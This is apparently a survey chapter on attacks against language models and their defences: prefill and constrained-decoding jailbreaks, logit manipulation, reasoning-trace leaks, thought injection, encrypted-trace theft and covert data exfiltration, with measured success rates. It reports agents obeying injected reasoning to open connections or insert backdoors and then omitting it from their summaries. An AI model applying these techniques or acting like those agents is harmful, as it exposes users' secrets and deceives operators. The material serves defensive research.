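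Attackers with white-box access can make a model skip its reasoning without a backdoor, by computing a string of tokens and adding it to a question. This worked on 86% to 100% of MATH-500 problems and 73% to 100% of AIME problems, depending on the model. But the researchers computed a separate string for each problem in this test, and strings made that way would be of little use to someone who plants text on a web page without knowing what users will ask.

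In the earlier version, a plain request to answer without thinking never worked on the DeepSeek models or QwQ but worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1. These results are weak evidence about newer commercial models, some of which, like Anthropic's, adjust their reasoning in response to such requests.

Model owners can also benefit from the same weakness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that inserts the end-of-reasoning marker when further reasoning looks redundant or unsafe. To defend against the attack, they fine-tuned models to resume their reasoning, but this gave only partial protection.

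## Forcing the form or the first words of the output

Each token a model generates depends on those before it, so the first words of an answer can steer the rest, just as an empty reasoning block can make a model skip its reasoning. Software that blocks some of the possible tokens at each step also steers the answer.

The first words of an answer matter especially for safety. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that safety training often teaches a model to begin its refusal immediately after a harmful request. If the answer already begins by agreeing, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

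In *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on five open models. When the models saw only a harmful question, 6.4% of their responses were harmful on average. Adding a single word of agreement after the question raised this to 25.0%, and adding a complete opening sentence raised it to 31.4%. The complete sentence raised the rate from 20.5% to 76.9% on Mistral 7B, but only from zero to 9.0% on the smaller Llama 2 model. Nearly all refusals (99.2%) began in one of four ways, such as with an apology or a statement that the model was unable to help.

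### A field that allows only "yes" or "no"

Operators use constrained decoding so that other software can read a model's output reliably. Suppose the kettle shop's application asks whether a kettle suits hard water, and its schema allows only "yes" or "no". Generation then works as follows:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit.
2. A parser compares the output so far with the schema and finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
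3. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and samples a token.
5. The new token joins the output, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

If $p(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$, and $m(v)$ is one for an allowed token and zero for any other, the new probability is

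$$p'(v) = \frac{m(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| First token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---:|---:|
| "It", as in "It depends" | 55% | 0% |
| "I", as in "I'm not sure" | 30% | 0% |
| "yes" | 6% | 75% |
| "no" | 2% | 25% |
| All others | 7% | 0% |

"Yes" is three times as likely as "no" both before and after masking. But the application now gets "yes" 75% of the time from a model that would have said something else 94% of the time. The shop's own schema removed the most likely answers without any attack, and a schema can remove a refusal in the same way.

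### Changing the scores directly

Attackers with white-box access can change the logits without a schema. Li and colleagues think safety training lowers the scores of tokens that would begin a harmful answer but leaves the model able to produce that answer. They call this "logit suppression". Their tool, VulMine, reverses it by forcing the model to begin by agreeing to the request, then blocking the usual refusals for the next few tokens. After that, the model continues on its own. VulMine tries several openings, and a separate ranking model selects the most promising ones.

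Across the five models, VulMine succeeded on an average of about 95.7% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. GCG, an older white-box attack that computes a string to add to the prompt, averaged about 69%. GCG matched VulMine on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so VulMine's advantage came from the other three. All five models are small by today's standards and date from 2023 or 2024.

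Li and colleagues also describe how this could harm people who never intended an attack. Someone could publish a copy of an open model with a small patch that changes the logits when certain prompts appear, and developers who build on that copy would inherit the behaviour. The model would otherwise behave normally, as with the backdoors described earlier, but unlike those backdoors, the patch would leave the weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal it.

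The 2024 survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* lists logit-based attacks as a separate class. Constrained decoding gives people without access to the model's weights some of the same control, because a customer who supplies a schema determines which tokens the software blocks.

### The Constrained Decoding Attack

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the control plane from the data plane and use schemas to obtain harmful answers. In their Constrained Decoding Attack, the schema first forces certain content into the model's output, and the model then continues from that content as it would from anything else it had written.

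The attack has two versions. EnumAttack puts the harmful request in a schema's list of permitted values, so the model has to write out the request before it reaches a field where it can write freely. DictAttack splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone, and the model puts the parts together.

A check on the prompt misses EnumAttack because the prompt can be entirely harmless. The first preprint of *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported an average success rate of 96.2% for an earlier version of the attack that also used the output of a weaker model. The version for the ACM CCS 2026 security conference omits that figure and concentrates on DictAttack. It tests 13 models on five sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judges whether each response fulfilled the request. The table shows success rates averaged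 over the five sets, measured with no check on the schema.

| Model | Direct request | EnumAttack | DictAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 98.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 97.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | – | 94.7% |

In DictAttack, GPT-4o mini sometimes failed to reassemble the request. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning rather than better safety. More capable models can therefore be more vulnerable to this attack.

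Zhang and colleagues also tested JBShield, a guard that looks for signs of an attack while the model processes the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of one prompt-based attack from 65.9% to zero. When the researchers moved the same requests into a schema, 74.1% succeeded with or without the guard.

It is less clear who the attacker would be. In an ordinary application, the operator's software supplies the schema. Zhang and colleagues' project page also lists malicious tools, compromised backends and pipelines that several parties share. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models, may supply their own definitions of what the output must contain.

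In the experiments, however, the same party controls both the prompt and the schema, as a customer trying to get around a provider's rules would. A malicious tool that controls only the schema could use EnumAttack, but DictAttack also needs a matching prompt. The most impressive results are therefore better evidence of the risk from dishonest customers than from malicious tools.

### An ordinary programming grammar

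Even a harmless schema can make a model less likely to refuse. In a small case study by Zhang and colleagues, just requiring JSON output roughly halved the probability that Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft, would refuse.

CodeSpear, an attack by a different group, relies entirely on this effect. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) ask a model for malicious code and restrict its output to the standard grammar of a programming language such as Python. A refusal in plain English isn't valid Python, so the software blocks it. The model has to write code, but its safety training has mostly taught it to refuse in sentences.

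The researchers tested ten models on 502 requests and used another model to judge the responses. The average success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8% on the five models they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on the five they accessed through commercial services.

A harmful response isn't necessarily useful to the attacker, so a second measure counts only code that carries out the requested malicious function. On MalwareBench, one of the two sets of requests, GPT-5's success rate rose from 31.9% to 50.1%, and its rate on the stricter measure rose from 4.1% to 19.1%. Both rates depend on the judge model, which agreed with human reviewers on 87% of a sample for the first measure and 85% for the second.

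GPT-5 often responded to the constraint with a placeholder statement that does nothing. This is a sensible way to refuse in code, but it works only if the grammar allows the placeholder. When Zhang, Lu and Li used a grammar that excluded it, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 on the other set, RMCBench, rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

CodeSpear is easier to detect than the Constrained Decoding Attack in one respect, because the harmful request remains in the prompt, where a filter could find it. Zhang, Lu and Li rule out input filters in their threat model because users can switch them off on their own machines and because filters slow down commercial services. The first reason is strong, but the second is weaker, since a provider might accept some delay for customers who set their own grammars.

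### Prefilled answers and prefilled reasoning

Prefill lets a caller write the first words of the model's output. Anyone who runs an open model can use it, because they control the software that builds the model's input.

Struppek and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open models. The main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five versions of each kind of prefill, which gave 115 attempts per request, and counted an attempt as successful only if two automatic judges agreed that the response gave substantial help.

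They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, because repetition alone defeats some models. In this test, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. With all the prefills available, the attack success rate approached 100% on nearly all the large recent models. The lowest rate was 75%, on Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model. Some reasoning models resisted generic prefills but failed against ones that matched how they normally start a response. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

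A caller may also be able to write part of a reasoning model's trace. Unlike imitation reasoning planted in a web page, this text goes directly into the model's own turn. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, compared prefilled reasoning and prefilled answers in 1,800 test cases. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to three models in six ways, using no answer prefix, a fixed one or one that fitted the request, each with and without prefilled harmful reasoning. The table shows the attack success rates.

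| Model | Reasoning inserted | No prefix | Fixed prefix | Fitted prefix |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| | Yes | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| | Yes | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Inserted reasoning had no effect alone but made the answer prefixes considerably more effective on two of the models. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where the inserted text stops. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal. The answer prefixes stopped mid-sentence, where the natural continuation is to comply. The results fit this explanation, but a direct test would also need reasoning that stops mid-sentence and answer prefixes that end with a complete sentence.

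Only DeepSeek's service has a separate field for editing the reasoning. For the other two models, Brůna and colleagues put a made-up reasoning block at the start of the answer. Gemini may therefore have responded to the block because it was a longer and more specific prefix, not because it looked like reasoning. Testing an equally long block of text that didn't look like reasoning would have helped separate these explanations. An uncensored model had also written a detailed harmful plan for each request, so some successful answers may have repeated material that the attacker already had.

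The study is also limited by its single set of requests and its single automatic judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is one of the three models under test. One researcher rescored 100 responses and agreed exactly with the judge on 92, but all 100 came from one combination of model and attack. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 99% and 1%, but they make smaller differences uncertain.

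Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, although up to 8% of its responses contained some harmful material before it stopped. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefill among its evaluation criteria, and that recent Claude models sometimes detect altered conversations. Either might explain the result, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

### Customer, attacker or both

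Most people who set a schema are ordinary customers. The kettle shop that accepts only "yes" or "no" blocks the answer the model would otherwise give and might mislead its shoppers, but it is using the feature as intended and breaks no rule.

A GPT-5 customer who applies a Python grammar to a request for malware is also an attacker, because they are using a documented feature to get around the provider's rules. If a tool supplier hides a harmful request in a schema that a customer's application loads, the supplier is the attacker and the customer is a victim.

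In all three cases, the provider may receive a valid schema from a paying account. Verifying the account doesn't distinguish them, and neither does checking the format, since CodeSpear uses the same grammar as an honest programmer. The provider has to consider the prompt and schema as a single request. External tools are simpler for the operator to handle, because it can treat their schemas as untrusted input, like a web page.

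Nobody else can enforce rules on an open model that runs on a private computer. The user could alter the model to remove its refusals instead of using prefill. Struppek and colleagues wrote most of their prefills with a version of Gemma 3 whose refusals had already been removed. Prefill benefits an attacker who has such a model because it gives access to a more capable model's knowledge without the need to alter that model too.

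### Checking schemas and restricting prefill

The most obvious fix for the Constrained Decoding Attack is to check the schema as well as the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard (an open safety classifier from Meta), OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attacks on AdvBench that each detected.

| What the guard reads | Attack | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o |
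|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schema only | EnumAttack | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Schema only | DictAttack | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Prompt and schema | DictAttack | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |

Checking schemas largely stops EnumAttack. Across the three models in the earlier table that faced both attacks, a Llama Guard check reduced its average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%. DictAttack mostly gets through, even when the guard reads both parts. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that DictAttack still succeeds 75.8% of the time against their strongest defence, but that figure is only for GPT-4o on AdvBench, with another copy of GPT-4o as the guard. In their table, Llama Guard detected slightly more attacks, which would put the success rate at about 71%.

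A guard that reads each request separately can also miss an attack whose parts arrive at different times. Rereading the whole conversation would solve this but take more computation with every turn. Checking the finished answer would make reconstructing the request unnecessary, but Zhang and colleagues object that it adds delay and can confuse an attack with legitimate safety research. They reported the attack to OpenAI and Google in early 2025 and can't tell what either company has changed since.

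Another of their proposals, still untested, is to keep a refusal available under every schema. In the kettle example, the field would also allow an answer such as "cannot say". A dishonest caller would leave this option out, so the provider would have to add it. Software that expects only two values might then fail, which would defeat the purpose of a strict format.

Providers can restrict prefill more easily. According to Brůna and colleagues, OpenAI's services ignore prefilled answers, and some newer Claude models reject them. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 had also stopped accepting prefill, but its OpenAI-compatible interface still accepted it, and the high success rates on Gemini came through that interface. A provider therefore has to restrict prefill on every interface it offers, and the developer of an open model can't restrict it at all.

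### Training models to recover

When defenders can't control the software running the model, training is their main remaining option. A trained model should stay safe even after an attacker has chosen its first words or blocked its usual refusal.

Circuit Breakers, an existing method, trains a model to redirect its internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with 50 requests. The training reduced the success rate of EnumAttack from 84% to 32% and of AutoDAN-Turbo, a prompt-based attack, from 82% to 6%. But when they combined the two attacks, 78% of attempts still succeeded. The schema also blocks the end-of-sequence token, so the model can't end its output when it detects harmful content. The training did little or no harm to the model's ability to produce valid structured output.

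CodeShield, the defence that Zhang, Lu and Li propose against CodeSpear, trains the model to write harmless code when it can't refuse in words. For each malicious request, the training data rank a plain refusal first, harmless code unrelated to the request second, and harmful code last. This order suits masking, which removes the refusal without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining outputs, so the model's safety depends on which of them it ranks next. The harmless code comes from a large collection and varies in structure, which makes it harder to exclude than GPT-5's placeholder.

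The table shows the average success rate of CodeSpear on three models. The comparison training used the same malicious requests but taught only plain refusals. The coding score is the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | CodeShield | Coding score, original / CodeShield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% / 66.9% |
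| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% / 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% / 46.9% |

Zhang, Lu and Li call the effect on ordinary programming acceptable, though Llama 3's score fell by nearly seven percentage points. They also tested an attacker who tightened the grammar over ten rounds to exclude the harmless code. The highest success rate was 12.6%, up from 7.9% for the same model and set of requests. They counted only the response from the final round, but a real attacker would keep a harmful program from any round, so the true risk could be higher.

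CodeShield could also cause problems for honest programmers. If the model mistakes a legitimate request for a malicious one while a grammar constrains its output, it may return valid code unrelated to the task. An automated application might then run that code without detecting that the model had effectively refused.

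## Leaks through reasoning traces and other outputs

When the kettle shop's assistant answers a question, its input may also contain the customer's address, earlier orders and the shop's passwords for other services. A leak requires a secret that the model can see, a channel that carries information about it, and someone who can observe that channel but isn't entitled to the secret. A card number in a reasoning trace leaks if the shop stores the trace in a log that every employee can open, but not if the provider deletes the trace unread.

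The channel doesn't have to carry a copy of the secret. Let $S$ be the secret and $O$ everything the observer sees. Nothing leaks only if

$$P(O = o \mid S = s) = P(O = o \mid S = s')$$

for every output $o$ and any two possible secrets $s$ and $s'$. In other words, the observer would see the same outputs equally often whatever the secret was. A model that prints a password clearly violates this condition, but so does one that writes slightly longer answers to customers with unpaid bills.

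Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests with invented secrets. Two cases concern flaws in commercial products, one in the encrypted reasoning of three providers and one in the images in Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers found both, and neither case includes a confirmed theft by criminals.

### Personal data in a readable trace

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models a piece of invented personal data, such as a name or phone number, and then asked for it. They assume that the assistant has a rule against repeating such data and that the attacker can read its trace and answer, perhaps in a stored log. They ran 100 trials for each model, type of data and style of question.

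The models repeated the item in 52.3% of trials on average when asked a plain question, and in 86.3% when the question asked for step-by-step reasoning. The increase was largest for OpenAI's o3, from 17% to 64%, and smallest for Mixtral, which already repeated the item in 92% of trials with a plain question. With step-by-step questions, the models repeated names in 97% of trials, social security numbers in 68% and credit card numbers in 42%.

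The comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning. The step-by-step question also included an instruction to recall the earlier conversation and a field for the final answer, which makes it a stronger request for the item. The count combines leaks in the trace with leaks in the answer, so it doesn't show how much the trace alone leaked.

In a separate experiment, Ahrend and colleagues varied the reasoning budget. The table shows the share of 90 runs that leaked at each limit. A limit of zero means reasoning was switched off.

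| Model | 0 tokens | 138 | 345 | 690 | 1,035 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 48.9% | 56.7% |

Four of the five models leaked more when they were allowed to reason, but the leakage stayed about the same as they reasoned for longer. This doesn't fit the earlier calculation, in which every extra token adds some risk. Models that repeat a phone number apparently do so early in their reasoning.

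o3's leakage kept rising, but Ahrend and colleagues attribute this to responses that the shorter limits cut off. The 138-token limit may have prevented leaks only by preventing o3 from finishing, so a small budget is a poor privacy control. The experiment also can't show what a decoy that adds 7,000 tokens would do, since its largest budget was about 1,000. For every model except o3, the three random seeds made no difference, so the 90 runs amount to only about 30 distinct trials.

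An operator can filter a readable trace before anyone sees or stores it. Ahrend and colleagues tested five filters on the outputs of all six models. Their risk-weighted score combines missed leaks and false alarms, with a card number weighted nine times as heavily as a name. A perfect filter would score 1.

| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted score | Lowest score on any model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
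| Fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address | 41% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and numbers | 56% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks but missed some of the most sensitive items, and it did badly on DeepSeek-R1's long traces. Operators therefore need to test a filter on traces from the model they use. These scores may also overstate how well the filters work in an application under attack, because nobody tried to deceive the filters. Discarding the trace without storing it avoids the problem, but the operator then can't use it to investigate errors.

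### Secrets in the trace, the answer or both

Thought injection is a form of prompt injection in which untrusted text imitates a model's reasoning. The text arrives in a user's message or a document rather than as prefilled reasoning, but the model may still treat the text's conclusions as its own.

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) gave three open models an invented database of 150 bank customers and told them not to share personal data. The models refused plain requests for it. The researchers then placed a short piece of imitation reasoning before the request, such as a claim that the model had already verified the user. They tried 100 such texts, with and without the markers that set off a reasoning trace, and repeated each attempt ten times per model.

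Of 6,000 runs, 629 leaked data. The table shows where the data appeared.

| Model | Leaking runs (of 2,000) | Only in the answer | Only in the trace | In both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 172 | 66.9% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 233 | 68.2% | 21.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 224 | 67.9% | 22.3% | 9.8% |
| All three | 629 | 67.7% | 20.8% | 11.4% |

A filter that reads only the answer would have missed about 131 of the leaking runs, and one that reads only the trace would have missed about 426. The remedy is to scan both the answer and the trace, including any reasoning that the operator receives from the provider but doesn't show to users. The study doesn't measure how much data escaped, because a run counted as a leak if a single complete entry, such as one name, appeared anywhere.

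Illendula and colleagues warn that removing reasoning markers from untrusted text as a defence can move leaks into the trace, because trace-only leaks made up a larger share of the leaks when the injected text had no markers. Without markers, Qwen3.8-27B leaked in 98 of 1,000 runs instead of 135, but its trace-only leaks, calculated from the reported percentages, rose from about 18 to 33. On GLM-5.3-Flash, all leaks fell from 134 to 38, and trace-only leaks, calculated the same way, fell from about 19 to 11. Removing the markers is therefore worthwhile on some models, provided that the operator also scans the trace.

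### Prompts that bring out a hidden trace

A provider may hide a model's reasoning traces to keep the traces themselves secret from competitors. A competitor can become a paying customer, collect the traces, and train a smaller model on them to copy some of the larger model's ability, a process called distillation.

In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts alone can make a model reveal its hidden reasoning trace. Their prompts contain worked examples with the reasoning written out in the visible answer, and the model tends to continue this pattern on a new question. They gave each model a system prompt forbidding it to disclose its reasoning. They tested only open models because they needed to record the real traces.

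They used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the visible reasoning matched the hidden trace. ROUGE-L gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On Qwen3-14B, asking the model to repeat its reasoning scored 0.13, while the worked examples scored 0.48.

In a later comparison of full traces, the scores for six models ranged from 0.19 to 0.64. The visible reasoning of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, matched the trace it wrote during the attack with a score of 0.62, as high as on Qwen3-14B. Lu and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B essentially immune because its visible reasoning had little in common with the trace it writes for the same question without the attack (0.16). That description is misleading because the attack apparently changed how the model reasoned and then exposed the new reasoning.

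To test whether the exposed reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it, using 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on MATH-500 and from 2.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 AIME. Training on the hidden traces themselves gave 70.3% and 13.3%, so the exposed reasoning was about as useful as the original. However, they chose the best version of each trained model by its scores on these same tests, so the scores are higher than they would be on new problems. The AIME gain is also only three or four problems out of 30.

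Two defences, a protective prompt and a method adapted from a filter for unusual text, made little consistent difference. Training modelled on SecAlign, an existing defence against prompt injection, reduced the match on Qwen3-14B from 0.48 to 0.15. But the share of answers that agreed with the model's normal ones also fell, from about 34% to 13%, so the defence may have worked partly by disrupting the response.

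Because a provider has both the hidden trace and the answer, it can block answers that copy long passages from the trace, though a paraphrase would still get through. The study didn't test this defense. Its experiments also included no commercial services, which may have such filters, so they don't show how well the attack would work on those services.

### Encrypted traces that strangers could use

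Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can return a model's reasoning to the customer's application as an encrypted block. An agent that pauses to call a tool may need its earlier reasoning when it continues, and returning the block lets the customer store that reasoning so the provider doesn't have to. Encryption prevents the customer from reading the block, and an authentication code lets the provider detect changes when the application sends it back.

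In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the services accepted blocks from other people's sessions, so the researchers didn't have to break the encryption. The services verified that a block was genuine but didn't check whether the current user, conversation and model were authorised to use it.

Standard cryptography provides a way to add this check. Let $r$ be the reasoning trace, $K$ the provider's key and $b$ the encrypted block. The provider can compute

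$$b = \mathrm{Enc}_K(r;\, A), \qquad A = (\text{user}, \text{conversation}, \text{model}),$$

where the block opens only if the service supplies the same $A$ again. If it takes $A$ from the current request, it will reject a stranger's block. The services behaved as if they left these identifiers out and used one key for everyone. There were exceptions, however. Blocks from Claude Fable 5 worked only with that model, so Anthropic had already separated at least one of its models from the others.

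Anyone with an ordinary account could use this gap to recover blocks as readable text. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, but on 120 programming problems its length closely followed the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported.

Developers often publish records of agent sessions, for instance so that others can check a benchmark result. The researchers recovered 315,320 traces from 6,708 public sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face. A language model searched these traces for private information and flagged 1,028 of them, from 328 sessions, or about one session in twenty.

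The paper reports 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Many of the personal items describe invented people, because some benchmarks give the agent a fictional identity. But real users' sessions exposed 62 API keys (credentials that programs use), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

Of the 704 items the researchers recovered from real users' traces, 640 were already public because they also appeared in the readable part of the session. The other 64 are the clearest measure of what the flaw added. Users may have deleted them from the readable text before publishing, or the application may have supplied them from its memory of earlier conversations. Asking an agent to clean up a session could itself cause a leak, because the model sometimes listed the values in its hidden trace before removing them.

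The cryptographer Matthew Green reported in May 2026 that encrypted blocks worked outside their original context. According to Green, the providers didn't acknowledge that such reuse had any security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported that the contents could be recovered, all three providers acknowledged the report. The researchers confirm that, as of August 2026, the providers' countermeasures prevent them from reproducing their main extraction results.

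The providers have therefore stopped the known attacks, but they may have done so by filtering those particular attacks rather than by tying every block to its owner. Others may also have read public logs before the fix, so developers should replace any credentials that an agent saw in a session they published. Before sharing a session, they should delete the encrypted blocks, since they can't check what those blocks contain.

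A lasting fix depends on whom the provider wants to keep out. Tying a block to a user stops strangers, but not customers who want to distil a model from the traces of their own requests. To hinder them, the provider could also tie the block to one model and to the exact conversation that precedes it, but this would interfere with useful features, such as switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task.

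The provider could instead store the traces itself and give customers only a random reference number, but this would require more storage and make the service more complex. The model would also still have to read its earlier reasoning and might repeat it, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

### Images, links and tool calls

An answer can send private data out of an application even if the attacker never sees the answer. If it contains an image that loads automatically, loading the image sends any private text in the image's address to an outside server. A link can leak data the same way, but the user usually has to click it.

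In 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a firm's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved the email when the employee later asked an ordinary question, it could follow the instructions and put confidential text into an image address, without the employee clicking anything.

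Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and reported that it had affected no customers.

The fix belongs in the software that displays the answer, which can refuse to load outside images or remove URLs that the model composed itself. A list of approved URLs helps only if none of them forwards data elsewhere. OWASP, a software-security organisation, has a category for failures to handle model output safely.

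Tool calls give an attacker more options, because an agent can open a network connection or change a file. In a second experiment, Illendula and colleagues hid imitation reasoning in a business document and asked agents to summarise it. One version was meant to make the agent open a connection through which an attacker could read secrets from the agent's computer, and the other to make it insert a backdoor into a software project. The table shows how often the agents completed each malicious task in 50 runs when the hidden text imitated the target model's own style.

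| Target model | Task | With reasoning markers | Without |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Open a connection | 42% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Insert a backdoor | 50% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open a connection | 16% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Insert a backdoor | 0% | 0% |

The same tasks written as ordinary instructions never succeeded. Illendula and colleagues conclude that the style of the text matters more than the request. But they took the imitation reasoning from traces in which the target model had carried out the task, so it also contained the model's own plan, which they acknowledge may explain part of the effect.

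The agents often gave no warning in their final summaries. When the hidden text had markers and imitated MiniMax-M2.5's style, that model did not mention the text in about 70% of runs, including runs in which the attack failed. A person or program that reads only the summary would miss many of these attacks.

Encrypted reasoning can also hide instructions. Panfilov and colleagues planted a block of encrypted reasoning in the record of a research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it uploaded its notes to an outside server after every change. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

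For tool calls, the operator should control the action itself. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to contact unknown servers, so the computer it runs on can block those connections. An agent that needs network access can ask for approval before it contacts a new address. The operator should also check the log of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's summary of what it did.

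### Signals without a copy of the secret

A model can give a secret away by avoiding it. Suppose that an assistant must protect the two-digit code 42, and a visitor asks for lists of random two-digit numbers. If the model never writes 42 but otherwise chooses evenly among 100 values, the chance that any other given value is missing from 500 numbers is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%.$$

On average, fewer than one of the 99 other values would be missing, so 42 would stand out.

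In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on eight commercial models. They gave each model a random number to keep private, and all eight refused direct requests for it. They then asked for harmless things such as lists of numbers. For each model, they trained a small language model to guess the secret from these responses, using examples with secrets they had chosen.

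The trained decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time on Opus and 44% on Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. With eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. These figures are for the most revealing combination of request and decoder. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked no measurable information about secrets of four or more digits.

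A missing number can't fully explain the four-digit results. By the calculation above, an observer would need about 92,000 numbers before a single missing value stood out, far more than the attack used. The models probably also avoided numbers that resemble the secret, which would fit the finding that the first digits were the easiest to recover.

Fairoze and colleagues measure avoidance with

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}},$$

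where $P(\text{secret})$ is the rate at which the secret appears among the model's $N$-digit numbers. A score of 1 means that it never appears, and 0 that it appears as often as chance predicts. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. The explanation is less complete than this suggests, because Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more. Another test provides stronger support. When the researchers put several numbers in the context, the decoder recovered only the one that the model had to protect.

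Emphatic instructions to keep a secret can make it leak more. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder identified 64% of digits under a long confidentiality policy, but its accuracy was about chance under a one-line instruction. Operators can't count on milder wording to help with every model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the secret almost completely under every instruction.

The attack on numbers has practical limits. The attacker needs to know the length of the secret and which model holds it, and the instruction has to single out the secret. Creative writing and other open-ended requests revealed almost nothing, so an assistant that only discusses one product would be a poor target.

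But a second experiment found a weaker signal in everyday tasks. A trained classifier predicted from Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary responses which facts about a user, such as a health condition, the model had in its memory. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14%, compared with 8% for a language model that checked the text for the fact. The test covered 15 facts about a single user profile.

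An attacker can also create a signal on purpose. In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues instructed a personal assistant to encode a Social Security number in the formatting of its messages. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 trials, where a simple filter could have caught it. Gemini never did, so its result is better evidence that a secret can get past a filter that looks only for literal copies.

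The safest remedy is to keep the secret out of the model's input. If an assistant needs to log in somewhere, a separate program can hold the password and log in when the model calls it. This doesn't work for information the model has to reason about, such as a health condition that affects its advice.

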